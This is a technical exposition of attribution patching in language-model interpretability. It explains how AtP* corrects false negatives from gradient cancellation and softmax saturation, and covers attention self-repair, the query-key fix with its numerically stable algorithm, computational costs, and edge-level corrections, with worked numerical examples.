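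The AtP* paper gives evidence that cancellation occurs in practice, using neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratio of the direct effect's size to the total effect's size was 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 over all neurons and 0.77 over those with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect is 11.2 times the size of the total, and overestimating it by 9% would bring the estimated total effect to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the overestimate would have to be 23%.

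The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain its low score. Its indirect effects might cancel one another, which GradDrop could also expose, but the ratio doesn't show whether they do. Two neurons on one prompt pair show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Kramár and colleagues add that cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when they average over many pairs. GradDrop also requires $L$ extra backward passes per pair, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results.

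GradDrop does not help with saturation because all its backward passes go through the same softmax derivative at the clean logits. A query whose gradient vanishes there gets a near-zero estimate from each of the $L$ passes.

### Attention self-repair

A patch can also move a head's attention without changing its output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It happens when several positions with large attention weights carry similar values. If a patch lowers the logit of one, the softmax shifts weight from that position to the others, which supply much the same information.

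Their proof that the gradient vanishes starts from the gradient on a logit, $p_j(g_j - b)$. Because the weights sum to one, $g_j - b$ is the weighted sum of the differences $g_j - g_k$, and so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k \neq j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Choose a small threshold $\epsilon$ and call a position significant if its weight is above $\epsilon$. Assume that $g$ is the same at every significant position, which is true if their values are identical. Now take a significant position $j$. If $k$ is also significant, then $g_j - g_k = 0$ and the term disappears. If $k$ is not significant, then $p_k$ is at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

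$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \epsilon\,p_j \sum_{k:\,p_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

which goes to zero with $\epsilon$. The bound can be loose for long prompts, because a thousand weights below 0.01 could together make up most of the head's attention. The gradient is certain to be small only if the insignificant positions have little weight in total.

When only one position is significant, the assumption holds automatically, and the inequality describes a head with one weight near 1. The gradient vanishes in both cases because $g$ hardly varies over the positions the head currently attends to.

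Edin and colleagues illustrate self-repair with three positions that have attention weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0]. The head's output is 1. If the metric is that output, $g$ equals the values and $b$ is 1, so all three logit gradients are zero: 0.5 × (1 − 1) for each of the first two positions and 0 × (0 − 1) for the third. The gradient on each of the first two weights is 1, so it becomes zero when it is backpropagated through the softmax. Removing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

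Activation patching of one key would have no effect here, which matches AtP's near-zero score. Recomputing the attention weights would not raise the score, because the position that gains weight has the same $g$ as the position that loses it.

To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights with the largest product of weight and gradient. They kept those in heads with at least two weights above 0.01, and counted a case as self-repair if $g$ varied by less than 10% (its standard deviation divided by its mean) across those positions. They found cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest logits together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the counts are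 harder to interpret because they depend on thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose only to get a set of cases they could plot.

### Both problems in one head

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a realistic version of this example has a very low but finite third logit. Logits of 0, 0 and −10 give weights of 0.49999, 0.49999 and 0.00002 and an output of 0.99998. The table shows how three patches affect this head.

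| Patch | Weights afterwards | Output | True change | AtP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key: its logit falls by 15 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 | 0.99995 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| Third key: its logit rises by 15 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | 0.013 | −0.987 | −0.0003 |
| Query: the first two logits both fall by 15 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | 0.013 | −0.987 | −0.0003 |

AtP gives all three patches nearly the same score, although the true effects differ by a factor of more than 40,000. The low score is right for the first key because of self-repair. For the third key, the score is about 2,900 times too small because the key's weight starts so close to zero that the softmax is flat there. Checking for saturation by looking for a weight near 1 would miss this, since the largest weight in the head is 0.5.

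The query patch has the same effect as the patch to the third key because both leave the same gaps between the logits. A query affects all of its head's logits at that position, so replacing it can take attention away from both redundant tokens at once. Activation patching can therefore measure their joint effect by replacing only the query, but not by replacing only one of the redundant keys.

### Whether redundant parts deserve credit

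For those keys, AtP and activation patching both give zero, and researchers disagree about whether zero is the right answer. Edin and colleagues think it is not, and use an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone is fatal. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so stopping them one at a time makes both seem innocent. Only stopping both reveals their responsibility. By the same reasoning, two redundant tokens should both get credit for an output that would disappear without them. Edin and colleagues' method changes the softmax gradient to approximate the effect of disturbing several logits together.

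This objection applies to activation patching as well as AtP, and others have raised it for neural networks in general. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, starts with a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. He expects such redundancy to be common in neural networks, since other researchers have pruned and distilled them with little loss of performance. He also discusses a related case in which a backup head takes over only after the main head is removed, so patching the backup alone would show no effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that a component may have a role in a behaviour even if intervening on the component does not change that behaviour.

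Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing components would not be a random sample. But he concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add up, and patching each one reveals its share. The joint removals by Edin and colleagues now provide an example of simultaneous redundancy inside attention, although they concern logits within one head, not whole components.

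Kramár and colleagues take the single-node patching effect as their ground truth, so a near-zero score for a redundant key with no effect of its own is not an error by their standard. They acknowledge that if later components compensate for a patched node, its measured effect can be much smaller than its direct effect. In the worst case, this adds false negatives that are missing from their evaluation. GradDrop probably offsets some of this, because one of its passes removes the compensating layer. They also doubt that ranking nodes by direct effect would be a better goal, because direct effects already take little compute to find for every node, and the ranking would miss any node that contributes only through other nodes.

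Whether a researcher should accept the zero seems to depend on the question. They should if they are asking what would happen if this one key changed, but not if they are asking which tokens the head relies on. Edin and colleagues say that the joint effect is the right one only if a disturbance would change several of the interacting logits. Their method assumes that it always does, an assumption they call naive.

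Patching in the opposite direction gives both redundant keys credit without any change to the method. Suppose the noise run differs from the clean run only in the first two logits, which are both −15 in the noise run. The noise run's output is 0.013, and restoring either key brings it back to almost 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this kind of redundancy an OR gate and give backup heads as a real example. AtP is also less misleading in this direction, because its estimate of 0.098 is about a tenth of the true effect of 0.987 but no longer close to zero.

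However, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that reversing the patch cannot find every node when the behaviour needs several of them together. Mueller recommends using both directions, but Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* performed notably worse on sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica when they measured effects by restoring clean values. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

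### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a query or key has a low score, one can substitute its noise value into the clean run's attention calculation, recompute the weights, and find the largest change in any weight. For a key, this includes the weights from every query that can attend to it. Kramár and colleagues used this measure to link many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B to saturation.

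If the largest change in attention weight is tiny, the patch barely changes where the head attends, and activation patching will usually find little effect too. This happens when a node hardly differs between the prompts, or when a head is saturated but the patch is too weak to move it. If the change is large, saturation is possible but not certain. In the three-position head, patching the first key changes a weight by 0.5 and patching the third changes one by 0.987, yet only the third key matters.

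The next step is therefore to multiply the change in each attention weight by its gradient $g$ and add up the products. A large total alongside a small AtP score points to saturation. If the total is small, the attention may have moved between positions with similar values, or the direct and indirect parts of $g$ may cancel. The head's output helps distinguish these cases, because moving attention between similar values leaves it almost unchanged. Removing one layer's gradient at a time, as GradDrop does, then shows whether cancellation is responsible.

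| Cause of the low score | Largest change in weight | Sum of weight changes × $g$ | Effect found by activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Large, if the patch is strong enough | Large | Large |
| Little difference between prompts | Small | Small | Small |
| Cancellation | Often large | Small, but larger when the gradient omits a certain layer | Can be large |
| Self-repair | Large | Small | Small |

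No established cut-off defines a large change, and even a modest change can matter if a key slightly shifts the attention of hundreds of queries. The sum in the third column also relies on the gradient from the attention weights onward, which can be wrong if a later part of the model responds nonlinearly. For each node still in doubt, activation patching settles the question with one more forward pass.

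## Recomputing attention for patched queries and keys

Patching a query or key changes the attention logits, which change the attention weights, which change the head's output and, through the later layers, the metric. AtP approximates this whole sequence linearly, using gradients from the clean prompt. The QK fix computes the step from logits to weights exactly. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key, subtract the clean attention weights from the result, and multiply each difference by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight. Activation patching also recomputes the softmax, but it must then run every later layer separately for each node.

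Kramár and colleagues avoid a similar problem for neurons by patching each neuron's value after its activation function, so the gradient approximation doesn't have to account for that nonlinearity. This isn't possible for queries and keys, because the attention weights after the softmax depend on both the query and every key it can attend to.

### Queries

Patching the query at one position changes only the attention weights at that position. The correction for queries takes three steps:

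1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights.
3. Combine each noise query with the clean keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights.

Let $\text{attn}(n)(x^{\text{clean}})$ be the clean attention weights for the query node $n$, and $\text{attn}(n)_{\text{patch}}$ the weights from step 3. Equations 6 and 7 of the AtP* paper then give the corrected estimate:

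$$\hat I^{Q}_{\text{AtPfix}}(n) = \sum_k \hat I_{\text{AtP}}(\text{attn}(n)_k)$$

$$= \big(\text{attn}(n)_{\text{patch}} - \text{attn}(n)(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\text{attn}(n)}\bigg|_{\text{attn}(n)\,=\,\text{attn}(n)(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

The first line treats each attention weight as its own node and sums the AtP estimates. The second line writes this sum as a dot product. The patched weights are computed with only one query replaced. The weights from the noise run come from noise queries and noise keys together, so using them would instead estimate the effect of replacing the head's whole attention pattern.

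Suppose a head has three keys with logits (6, 0, 0) on the clean prompt, so the attention weights are about (0.995, 0.002, 0.002). Suppose also that the gradients with respect to these weights are (1, −1, 0). If a noise query changes the logits to (−4, 3, 0), the new weights are about (0.001, 0.952, 0.047). Multiplying the changes in the weights by the gradients and adding the results gives −0.994 − 0.949 = −1.943. Plain AtP gives −0.088 for the same query, which is about 22 times too small.

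One matrix multiplication is enough for all the queries in a head. Row $t$ of the result contains the logits for the noise query at position $t$, and no other row depends on that query. The softmax of each row therefore gives the correct attention weights for one patched query, and the whole calculation takes about as much compute as the head's ordinary attention.

### Why keys are harder

A key has a separate effect on every query that can read it. Let $\Delta_t\,\text{attn}(q)$ be the change in all of query $q$'s weights when only the key at position $t$ takes its noise value, and let $g^{(q)}$ be the metric's gradient on those weights. The corrected estimate for the key, Equation 10 in the AtP* paper, adds up the contributions from all the queries:

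$$\hat I^{K}_{\text{AtPfix}}(n^k_t) = \sum_{q \,\ge\, t} \Delta_t\,\text{attn}(q)^{\top} g^{(q)}$$

The direct way to calculate this is to patch one key, recompute the attention weights of every query that attends to it, and repeat for each key. With $T$ tokens there are up to $T$ keys, $T$ queries per key and $T$ weights per query, so the number of weights to compute grows as $O(T^3)$. In a 1,024-token prompt, a single head has 524,800 query-key pairs, counting only the keys each query can attend to, and the direct method computes about 358 million weights for that head.

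The attention weights must be recomputed separately for each patched key. Multiplying the clean queries by all the noise keys and applying the softmax to each row, as for queries, would give the weights for a head in which every key has changed at once. Suppose patching the first key in the example lowers its logit from 6 to −4, and patching the second raises its logit from 0 to 10. The effects through the attention weights are −1.479 for the first key alone, −1.957 for the second alone, and −1.993 for both together. The joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects, so there is no simple way to divide it between the two keys.

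### Deriving the fast method

The faster method uses the fact that patching one key leaves the proportions among the other weights unchanged. Take one query with clean weights $p$, and let the patch change the weight on key $t$ from $p_t$ to $p_t'$, so that $\Delta p_t = p_t' - p_t$. The other weights must then sum to $1 - p_t'$ instead of $1 - p_t$, so each of them is multiplied by the same factor, $(1-p_t')/(1-p_t)$. For every other key $i$, the change is

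$$\Delta p_i = p_i\left(\frac{1-p_t'}{1-p_t} - 1\right) = -\,p_i\,\frac{\Delta p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Defining $s_t = \Delta p_t/(1-p_t)$ turns this into $\Delta p_i = -s_t\,p_i$. For the patched key itself, $\Delta p_t = s_t(1-p_t)$. Both cases fit into one vector equation, where $\text{onehot}(t)$ is a vector with 1 at position $t$ and 0 everywhere else:

$$\Delta_t\,p = s_t\,\big(\text{onehot}(t) - p\big)$$

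The dot product with the gradient $g$ is the contribution of this query to the key's score:

$$r_t = s_t\,(g_t - b), \qquad b = p \cdot g$$

The average $b$ is the same for every key, so it needs to be computed only once per row. Each key then needs a fixed number of further operations. This takes $O(T)$ operations for one query and $O(T^2)$ for all the queries in a head.

To find $s_t$, the method needs the patched weight $p_t'$. The weight is a sigmoid of its own logit, so the patch adds $\delta_t$ to its log-odds:

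$$p_t' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \delta_t\right)$$

Multiplying the clean queries by the noise keys gives every $\delta_t$ at once. This is the same matrix as in the incorrect shortcut, but the method uses each entry separately instead of putting a whole row through the softmax.

Plain AtP gives $p_t\,\delta_t\,(g_t - b)$ for the same query and key, so the correction replaces $p_t\,\delta_t$ with $s_t$. If $z$ is the head's clean output and $v_t$ is the value at position $t$, the output after patching the key is $z + s_t(v_t - z)$. The patch therefore moves the output along the straight line through $z$ and $v_t$. AtP finds the correct line but can badly misestimate how far the output moves along it.

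The largest possible $s_t$ is 1, when the patch gives the key all the attention and the output becomes $v_t$. The smallest is $-p_t/(1-p_t)$, when the key loses all its attention and the output becomes the average of the other values in their old proportions. This minimum is −1 when $p_t = 0.5$ and −999 when $p_t = 0.999$. A very negative $s_t$ is therefore possible only when the key starts with nearly all the attention, in which case $g_t - b$ is tiny and the large factor offsets this.

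In the head that Edin and colleagues use to illustrate self-repair, $s_t$ cannot fall below −1 for either redundant key, so both keys' scores stay near zero.

### Algorithm 4

Computing $r_t$ directly from its formula can fail because some of the intermediate numbers are too large or too close to 1 for a computer to represent. Algorithm 4 in the AtP* paper therefore works mostly with logarithms. It handles one query at a time, taking as inputs the clean logits $a$, the patched logits $a^{\text{patch}}$ and the gradients $g$.

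1. Find the position $t^*$ with the largest clean logit.
2. Calculate the logarithm of each clean weight, $\ell_t = a_t - a_{t^*} - \log\sum_m e^{a_m - a_{t^*}}$.
3. Convert these to log-odds, $d_t = \ell_t - \log(1 - e^{\ell_t})$.
4. Recalculate the log-odds of the leading key directly from the logits: its own logit minus the logarithm of $\sum_{m \ne t^*} e^{a_m}$.
5. Add the logit change to the log-odds and convert back, which gives the logarithm of the patched weight, $\ell_t^{\text{patch}} = \log\sigma(d_t + a_t^{\text{patch}} - a_t)$.
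6. Take the difference $\Delta\ell_t = \ell_t^{\text{patch}} - \ell_t$, and calculate $b$ from the clean weights and the gradients.
7. Calculate $s_t$ for each key, with one formula if its weight rises and another if it does not, and return $r_t = s_t(g_t - b)$.

Step 2 subtracts the largest logit, a common precaution against overflow. Without it, a logit of 100 would require computing $e^{100}$, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $e^{88.7}$. The subtraction makes every exponent zero or negative and leaves the weights unchanged.

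Step 4 handles saturation. With clean logits of (20, 0, 0), the leading weight differs from 1 by about four billionths, too small a difference for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Step 3 would therefore compute $\log(1-1)$ and return infinite log-odds. Any finite change in the logit would then leave the weight at exactly 1, and step 7 would add infinity to minus infinity, which gives no valid score. Step 4 returns the correct log-odds, $20 - \log 2 \approx 19.3$. It uses the same trick as step 2, subtracting the largest of the remaining logits before exponentiating.

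Both formulas in step 7 come from rewriting the definition of $s_t$:

$$s_t = \frac{p_t' - p_t}{1 - p_t} = e^{d_t}\big(e^{\Delta\ell_t} - 1\big)$$

If a patch raises the logarithm of a weight from −100 to nearly 0, $e^{\Delta\ell_t}$ is about $e^{100}$ and overflows, although $s_t$ is only about 1. When the weight rises, Algorithm 4 therefore adds the exponents before taking the exponential:

$$s_t = e^{\,d_t + \Delta\ell_t + \log(1 - e^{-\Delta\ell_t})}$$

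When the weight falls, $\Delta\ell_t$ is negative. The term $e^{-\Delta\ell_t}$ could then overflow, and the logarithm would have a negative argument. The second formula avoids both problems:

$$s_t = -\,e^{\,d_t + \log(1 - e^{\Delta\ell_t})}$$

If a key is the same in both runs, $\Delta\ell_t$ is zero, the exponent is minus infinity, and the score is correctly zero. The first token's query can attend to only one key, so $1-p_t$ is exactly zero and $s_t$ is undefined. The code can skip this query because its attention weight cannot change.

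Even with these precautions, the last subtraction can lose precision. For a leading key, $g_t$ and $b$ are nearly equal, and $s_t$ multiplies any rounding error in their difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight whose log-odds exceed about 17 rounds to 1, and the difference is lost. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, this happens at a weight of about 0.998. Calculating the score in a more precise format helps. Another option for the leading key is the equivalent form $\Delta p_t\,(g_t - \bar g)$, which does not multiply a tiny difference by a huge factor. Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the other keys, weighted in their clean proportions.

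### The three-key example

Return to the head with logits (6, 0, 0) and weight gradients (1, −1, 0), and suppose that the noise value of the first key lowers its logit to −4. The other two keys are the same in both runs. Algorithm 4 produces the following numbers for the first key:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean weight, $p_1$ | 0.99507 |
| Average gradient, $b$ | 0.99260 |
| Clean log-odds, $d_1 = 6 - \log 2$ | 5.307 |
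| Patched log-odds, $d_1 - 10$ | −4.693 |
| Patched weight, $p_1'$ | 0.00907 |
| Scaling factor, $s_1$ | −199.87 |
| Difference, $g_1 - b$ | 0.00740 |
| Contribution, $s_1(g_1 - b)$ | −1.479 |

Plain AtP multiplies the same difference by $p_1\delta_1$, or 0.99507 × (−10), and gets −0.074. The corrected value is 20 times larger.

Recomputing all three weights directly gives the same result as the fast method. The softmax of (−4, 0, 0) is (0.0091, 0.4955, 0.4955). The dot product of the gradients with these weights is 0.0091 − 0.4955 = −0.4864, compared with 0.9926 for the clean weights, a difference of −1.479.

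Suppose instead that the patch raises the second key's logit from 0 to 10. Its weight then rises from 0.0025 to 0.982, $s_2$ is 0.982 and $g_2 - b$ is −1.993. The contribution is −1.957, whereas plain AtP gives −0.049. Because $g_2 - b$ is already large, the correction comes entirely from replacing the tiny rise in weight that AtP predicts with the actual rise.

In a longer prompt, a key's score is the sum of such contributions over all the queries that attend to it, and these contributions can have opposite signs. If one query contributes 1.2 and another −1.1, the key's score is 0.1, and activation patching also gives 0.1 if the rest of the model is linear. The implementation should take the absolute value only after summing the contributions over queries, because activation patching replaces the key for all queries at once.

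### The cost

Kramár and colleagues estimate that the QK fix takes less extra compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. The query calculation takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass, and the fast key calculation takes no more than that. The QK fix does not rerun the MLP layers, which are also part of a full forward pass.

The QK fix therefore raises the total compute for AtP from roughly four forward passes to less than six. The recomputed changes in attention weights don't depend on the gradient, so GradDrop can reuse them in all its backward passes.

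Memory can be a tighter limit than compute. The method needs the individual attention weights, the clean and patched logits, and a gradient for every weight. Across all the heads of GPT-2 XL, a 1,024-token prompt produces about 630 million query-key pairs, so storing one 32-bit number per pair takes 2.5 gigabytes. Processing one layer at a time during the backward pass can reduce this, because one layer's contributions do not depend on another layer's attention weights.

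### What the gradient still approximates

The corrected estimate still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights. This approximation is exact for the first step, because the head's output is a weighted sum of the values and the patch does not change those values. The estimate for a query therefore equals the exact change in the head's output multiplied by the gradient at that output.

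Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) write the calculation in this second form in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They recompute a head's output at one position after patching a single query, key or value, and multiply the change by the gradient at the output. They wanted separate scores for connections between token positions, which earlier automatic methods had added together. They therefore score a key's effect on each query separately, whereas the QK fix adds these effects into one score for the key.

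Haklay and colleagues found some evidence that summing scores across positions can hide important effects. They ranked connections in GPT-2 Small once by summing signed scores across positions and once by summing absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different subsets of the data. They did not test how much of their method's improvement comes from recomputing the softmax, because the method they compared it with also differed in ignoring token positions.

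The QK fix multiplies the change in the head's output by a gradient, so this step has the same weakness as AtP does for a patched head output. The three-key example shows that the estimated final effect can be wrong even when the change in attention weights is correct. Suppose the head's output is a single number $u$, which falls from 0.993 to −0.486, and a later neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged but outputs zero for negative ones.

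| What the neuron receives | Plain AtP | QK fix | True change in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | −0.074 | −1.479 | −0.993 |
| $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| $u - 0.95$ | −0.074 | −1.479 | −0.043 |

In the first row, the QK fix gives an estimate about 50% too large, because the neuron's output cannot fall below zero, but it is still much better than plain AtP. In the second row, the neuron is off on the clean prompt, so its gradient is zero. The QK fix therefore multiplies the correct weight changes by zero, and the query or key remains a false negative. In the third row, the neuron switches off after only a small fall in $u$. The QK fix is then much less accurate than plain AtP, and could place an unimportant node near the top of the ranking. Verification would expose that error with one forward pass, but it would probably never reach the node in the second row.

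The QK fix can also misestimate the effect of patching a key, because a patched key may change the head's output at hundreds of positions and the fix adds up the effects as if each change happened alone. For example, if a later layer needs only one of two outputs, losing both could have a large effect even though losing either one alone has none.

Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, is another source of error. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the patch changes the clean vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the correct result is (0.71, 0.71), but the gradient approximation gives (1, 1). If the patch changes it only to (1, 0.1), the error is about 0.005. Nanda had suggested treating the length as fixed during the backward pass. In the toy model, this makes the approximation more accurate for large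 changes in direction, but often less accurate for small ones. Kramár and colleagues expect the changes to be small for almost all the nodes they study, including queries and keys, so they do not recommend fixing the length for those nodes.

The metric can also be nonlinear. Suppose a model chooses between only two next tokens, and the logit of "Spain" is 6 higher than that of the alternative. If a patch lowers this lead by 10, the negative log probability of "Spain" rises by 4.02, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.025. Every node's estimate is multiplied by the same small slope, so the slope need not change their ranking on a single prompt pair. But it varies between pairs, so averaging over pairs gives less weight to those on which the model is most confident. Using the difference between the two logits as the metric would avoid this problem. Kramár and colleagues note that this metric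 could favour AtP for that reason, and that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. They tried three metrics on Pythia-12B and found some evidence that the choice of metric makes little difference to AtP*.

It is less certain how large the remaining error is in practice. Zhang and Wang argue that most of AtP's error comes from the network after the patched component, and that AtP*, as a local correction, cannot remove it. As part of their evidence, they patched neurons before the activation function and tried to correct the error with $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\,\delta^2$, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ is its input. The result was worse than no correction. But this formula leaves out the gradient from the neuron to the metric, so it doesn't account for how strongly, or even in which direction, the neuron affects the metric. The QK fix includes that gradient, so the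 test is weak evidence against it. Zhang and Wang did not run AtP* itself.

Another result from the same paper suggests that local nonlinearity matters quite a lot. Patching a neuron before its activation function differs from patching it after by only that one step, yet a second-order correction for the whole network reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before the function and by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it.

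Their measurements on attention heads are more informative about the QK fix, because they patched each head's output, and the QK fix also relies on the gradient from that point onward. They averaged AtP's absolute error over the five heads with the largest measured effects and divided the average by the range of measured effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. It was 18% for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. These figures do not transfer directly to queries and keys, since replacing a whole output also changes the values that the head carries over. But they show that the linear approximation after a head can be poor even for the heads that matter most.

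In GPT-2, for example, head 11 in layer 4, which responds to repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest measured effect, but AtP underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The QK fix would not change this head's score, because it corrects only queries and keys. Even with the fix, AtP could still underestimate a query or key that matters mainly because it changes the output of such a head.

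Kramár and colleagues give no evidence on how closely AtP*'s estimates match measured effect sizes, so a researcher who wants to report a node's effect size still has to measure it by activation patching.

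## Components that act through a later head's queries and keys

A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so they depend on what earlier neurons and heads write there. If an early neuron matters because it changes where a later head attends, attribution patching can also give that neuron a near-zero score when the head's softmax is saturated. The QK fix corrects the scores of the head's own queries and keys, but not the neuron's score.

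### How the near-zero gradient reaches earlier layers

Let $m$ be the value of an earlier node, such as a neuron or the output of a head. Backpropagation computes its gradient by adding up contributions from everything that reads the node's output directly:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sum_{c} \left(\frac{\partial c}{\partial m}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c}$$

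Here $c$ runs over the later queries, keys, values and neurons that receive the node's contribution to the residual stream, and over the model's final output. If $c$ is a query in a saturated head, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial c$ is close to zero, so the product is small even if the node changes the query a lot. The same happens for a key when all the queries that attend to it are saturated.

If a patch to the node changes logit $j$ by $\delta_j$, the route through one query adds $\sum_j p_j(g_j - b)\,\delta_j$ to the node's AtP estimate. This is the same expression as for a patched query, except that $\delta_j now includes only the change that this one node causes. The size of the error therefore depends on how much patching the node alone changes the logits.

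The problem can extend back through several layers. Suppose one neuron activates a second neuron, which changes the query. The second neuron's gradient along this route is near zero, so the first neuron's is too. Most nodes also affect the output in other ways, such as through values or unsaturated heads, and the gradient still includes those effects. Attribution patching is therefore most likely to miss nodes that matter mainly because they change where a saturated head attends.

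Suppose a neuron writes a feature that a later head's query reads, and that head has two keys. On the clean prompt, the neuron is inactive and the first key's logit is 6 higher than the second's. Each unit of activation lowers this gap by 2, and the neuron's activation on the noise prompt is 5, so patching the neuron changes the gap from 6 to −4. As in the earlier two-key example, moving all of the head's attention to the second key would raise the metric by 2.

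| Score | Plain AtP | AtP with the QK fix | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later query | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| The neuron that changes it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.96 |

The query and the neuron have the same effect, but the QK fix finds only the query. A researcher who verifies the top-ranked components would learn that this head's attention matters at this position, but not which neuron controls it.

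A large corrected score for a query doesn't always mean that AtP has missed an earlier node. Suppose instead that ten neurons each lower the gap by 1. Patching any one of them changes the gap from 6 to 5 and raises the metric by only 0.008, while patching the query raises it by 1.96. AtP scores each neuron at 0.005, which is too low but not seriously misleading, because the actual effect of patching one neuron is also small. A false negative occurs only when a single node can change the attention substantially on its own.

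Ordinary backpropagation cannot carry the QK fix's correction to earlier layers, because it uses the same logit gradient for every earlier node, while the correction depends on how far each node moves the logits. The neuron that lowers the gap by 10 has a true effect about 40 times its AtP estimate, but for a neuron that lowers it by 1, the ratio is only 1.7.

Kramár and colleagues apply the QK fix only to queries and keys. In their experiments on neurons, AtP\* therefore differs from AtP only by GradDrop, which cannot restore a gradient that vanishes in the softmax. They compare the neuron scores with activation patching on the whole model, so any neurons missed because of saturated attention count as errors for both methods. But they don't report how many of the missed neurons act through saturated attention.

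### Correcting the connection between two nodes

Appendix C.2 of the AtP\* paper describes a version that can score the neuron's effect on the query. It estimates the effects of edges, the direct connections between an earlier node and a later one. To measure an edge by activation patching, a researcher lets the earlier node's noise value change the later node while keeping everything between them at its clean value. The earlier node then affects the rest of the model only through the change in the later node.

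The ordinary first-order estimate for an edge is a dot product of two vectors. The first is the change that the earlier node makes to the residual stream. The second is the metric's gradient with respect to the residual stream where the later node reads it, counting only the route through that node. Each vector depends on only one node, so two forward passes and one backward pass give the vectors for every edge. If the later node is a query in a saturated head, the second vector is close to zero, and the estimate fails as before.

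For an edge into a query, the corrected version works as follows:

1. Calculate the change that the earlier node makes to the residual stream.
2. Multiply this change by the head's query matrix and then by the clean keys, to get the change in each attention logit.
3. Add these changes to the clean logits and recompute the softmax.
4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by the metric's gradient on that weight, and add up the results.

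The first two steps are linear except for layer normalization, which the method approximates. For an edge into a key, step 2 uses the key matrix and the clean queries, and in step 3 the fast key method replaces the full softmax. In the example, the edge from the neuron to the query scores 1.96, which equals the neuron's true effect.

The query-key correction fixes only the last connection before the softmax. If one neuron acts through a second neuron, the correction gives a good estimate for the edge from the second neuron to the query. The estimate for the edge from the first neuron to the second still uses the second neuron's ordinary gradient, which is close to zero, so a researcher could find the second neuron and still miss the first.

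Kramár and colleagues also suggest a similar correction for edges into neurons. It estimates the change in a neuron's input linearly, then recomputes the activation function. This correction helps when the neuron is in a flat region of its activation function, but it does not restore a gradient that vanishes later, in attention. They leave GradDrop out of their recommended edge version because separate edge scores can already reveal paths that cancel.

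The correction is much more expensive for edges than for nodes, because each earlier node needs its own softmax calculation for every later query or key. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $d_{\text{key}}$ the length of a key vector and $d_{\text{resid}}$ the size of the residual stream. For edges into queries and keys, the QK fix multiplies the cost of scoring each pair by the smaller of two terms:

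$$\frac{T+1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d_{\text{key}}\,(2d_{\text{resid}} + T + 1)}{2d_{\text{resid}}}$$

The two terms come from different ways of calculating the logit changes. The plain estimate takes one dot product of length $d_{\text{resid}}$ per edge. The first term comes from combining the query matrix with the clean keys in advance, then taking one such dot product for each position the query can attend to, of which there are $(T+1)/2$ on average. The second term comes from converting the change in the residual stream into a change in the query, which takes $d_{\text{resid}}d_{\text{key}}$ multiplications, then taking the dot product of this shorter vector with each key.

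| Prompt length | First term | Second term | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10.5 | 128.3 | 10.5 |
| 1,024 tokens | 512.5 | 140.8 | 140.8 |

These figures assume a key dimension of 128 and a residual dimension of 5,120. With those dimensions, the second way starts to take less compute at about 260 tokens. Edges into values need no correction. When they are included, the correction multiplies the compute needed to score all edges from earlier heads to later ones by about 7 at 20 tokens and 94 at 1,024.

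The overhead applies only to comparing pairs of nodes, but in many cases this already takes more compute than running the model. In Pythia-2.8B, plain edge scoring takes more compute than preparing the vectors for the dot products, even if each MLP layer counts as one node.

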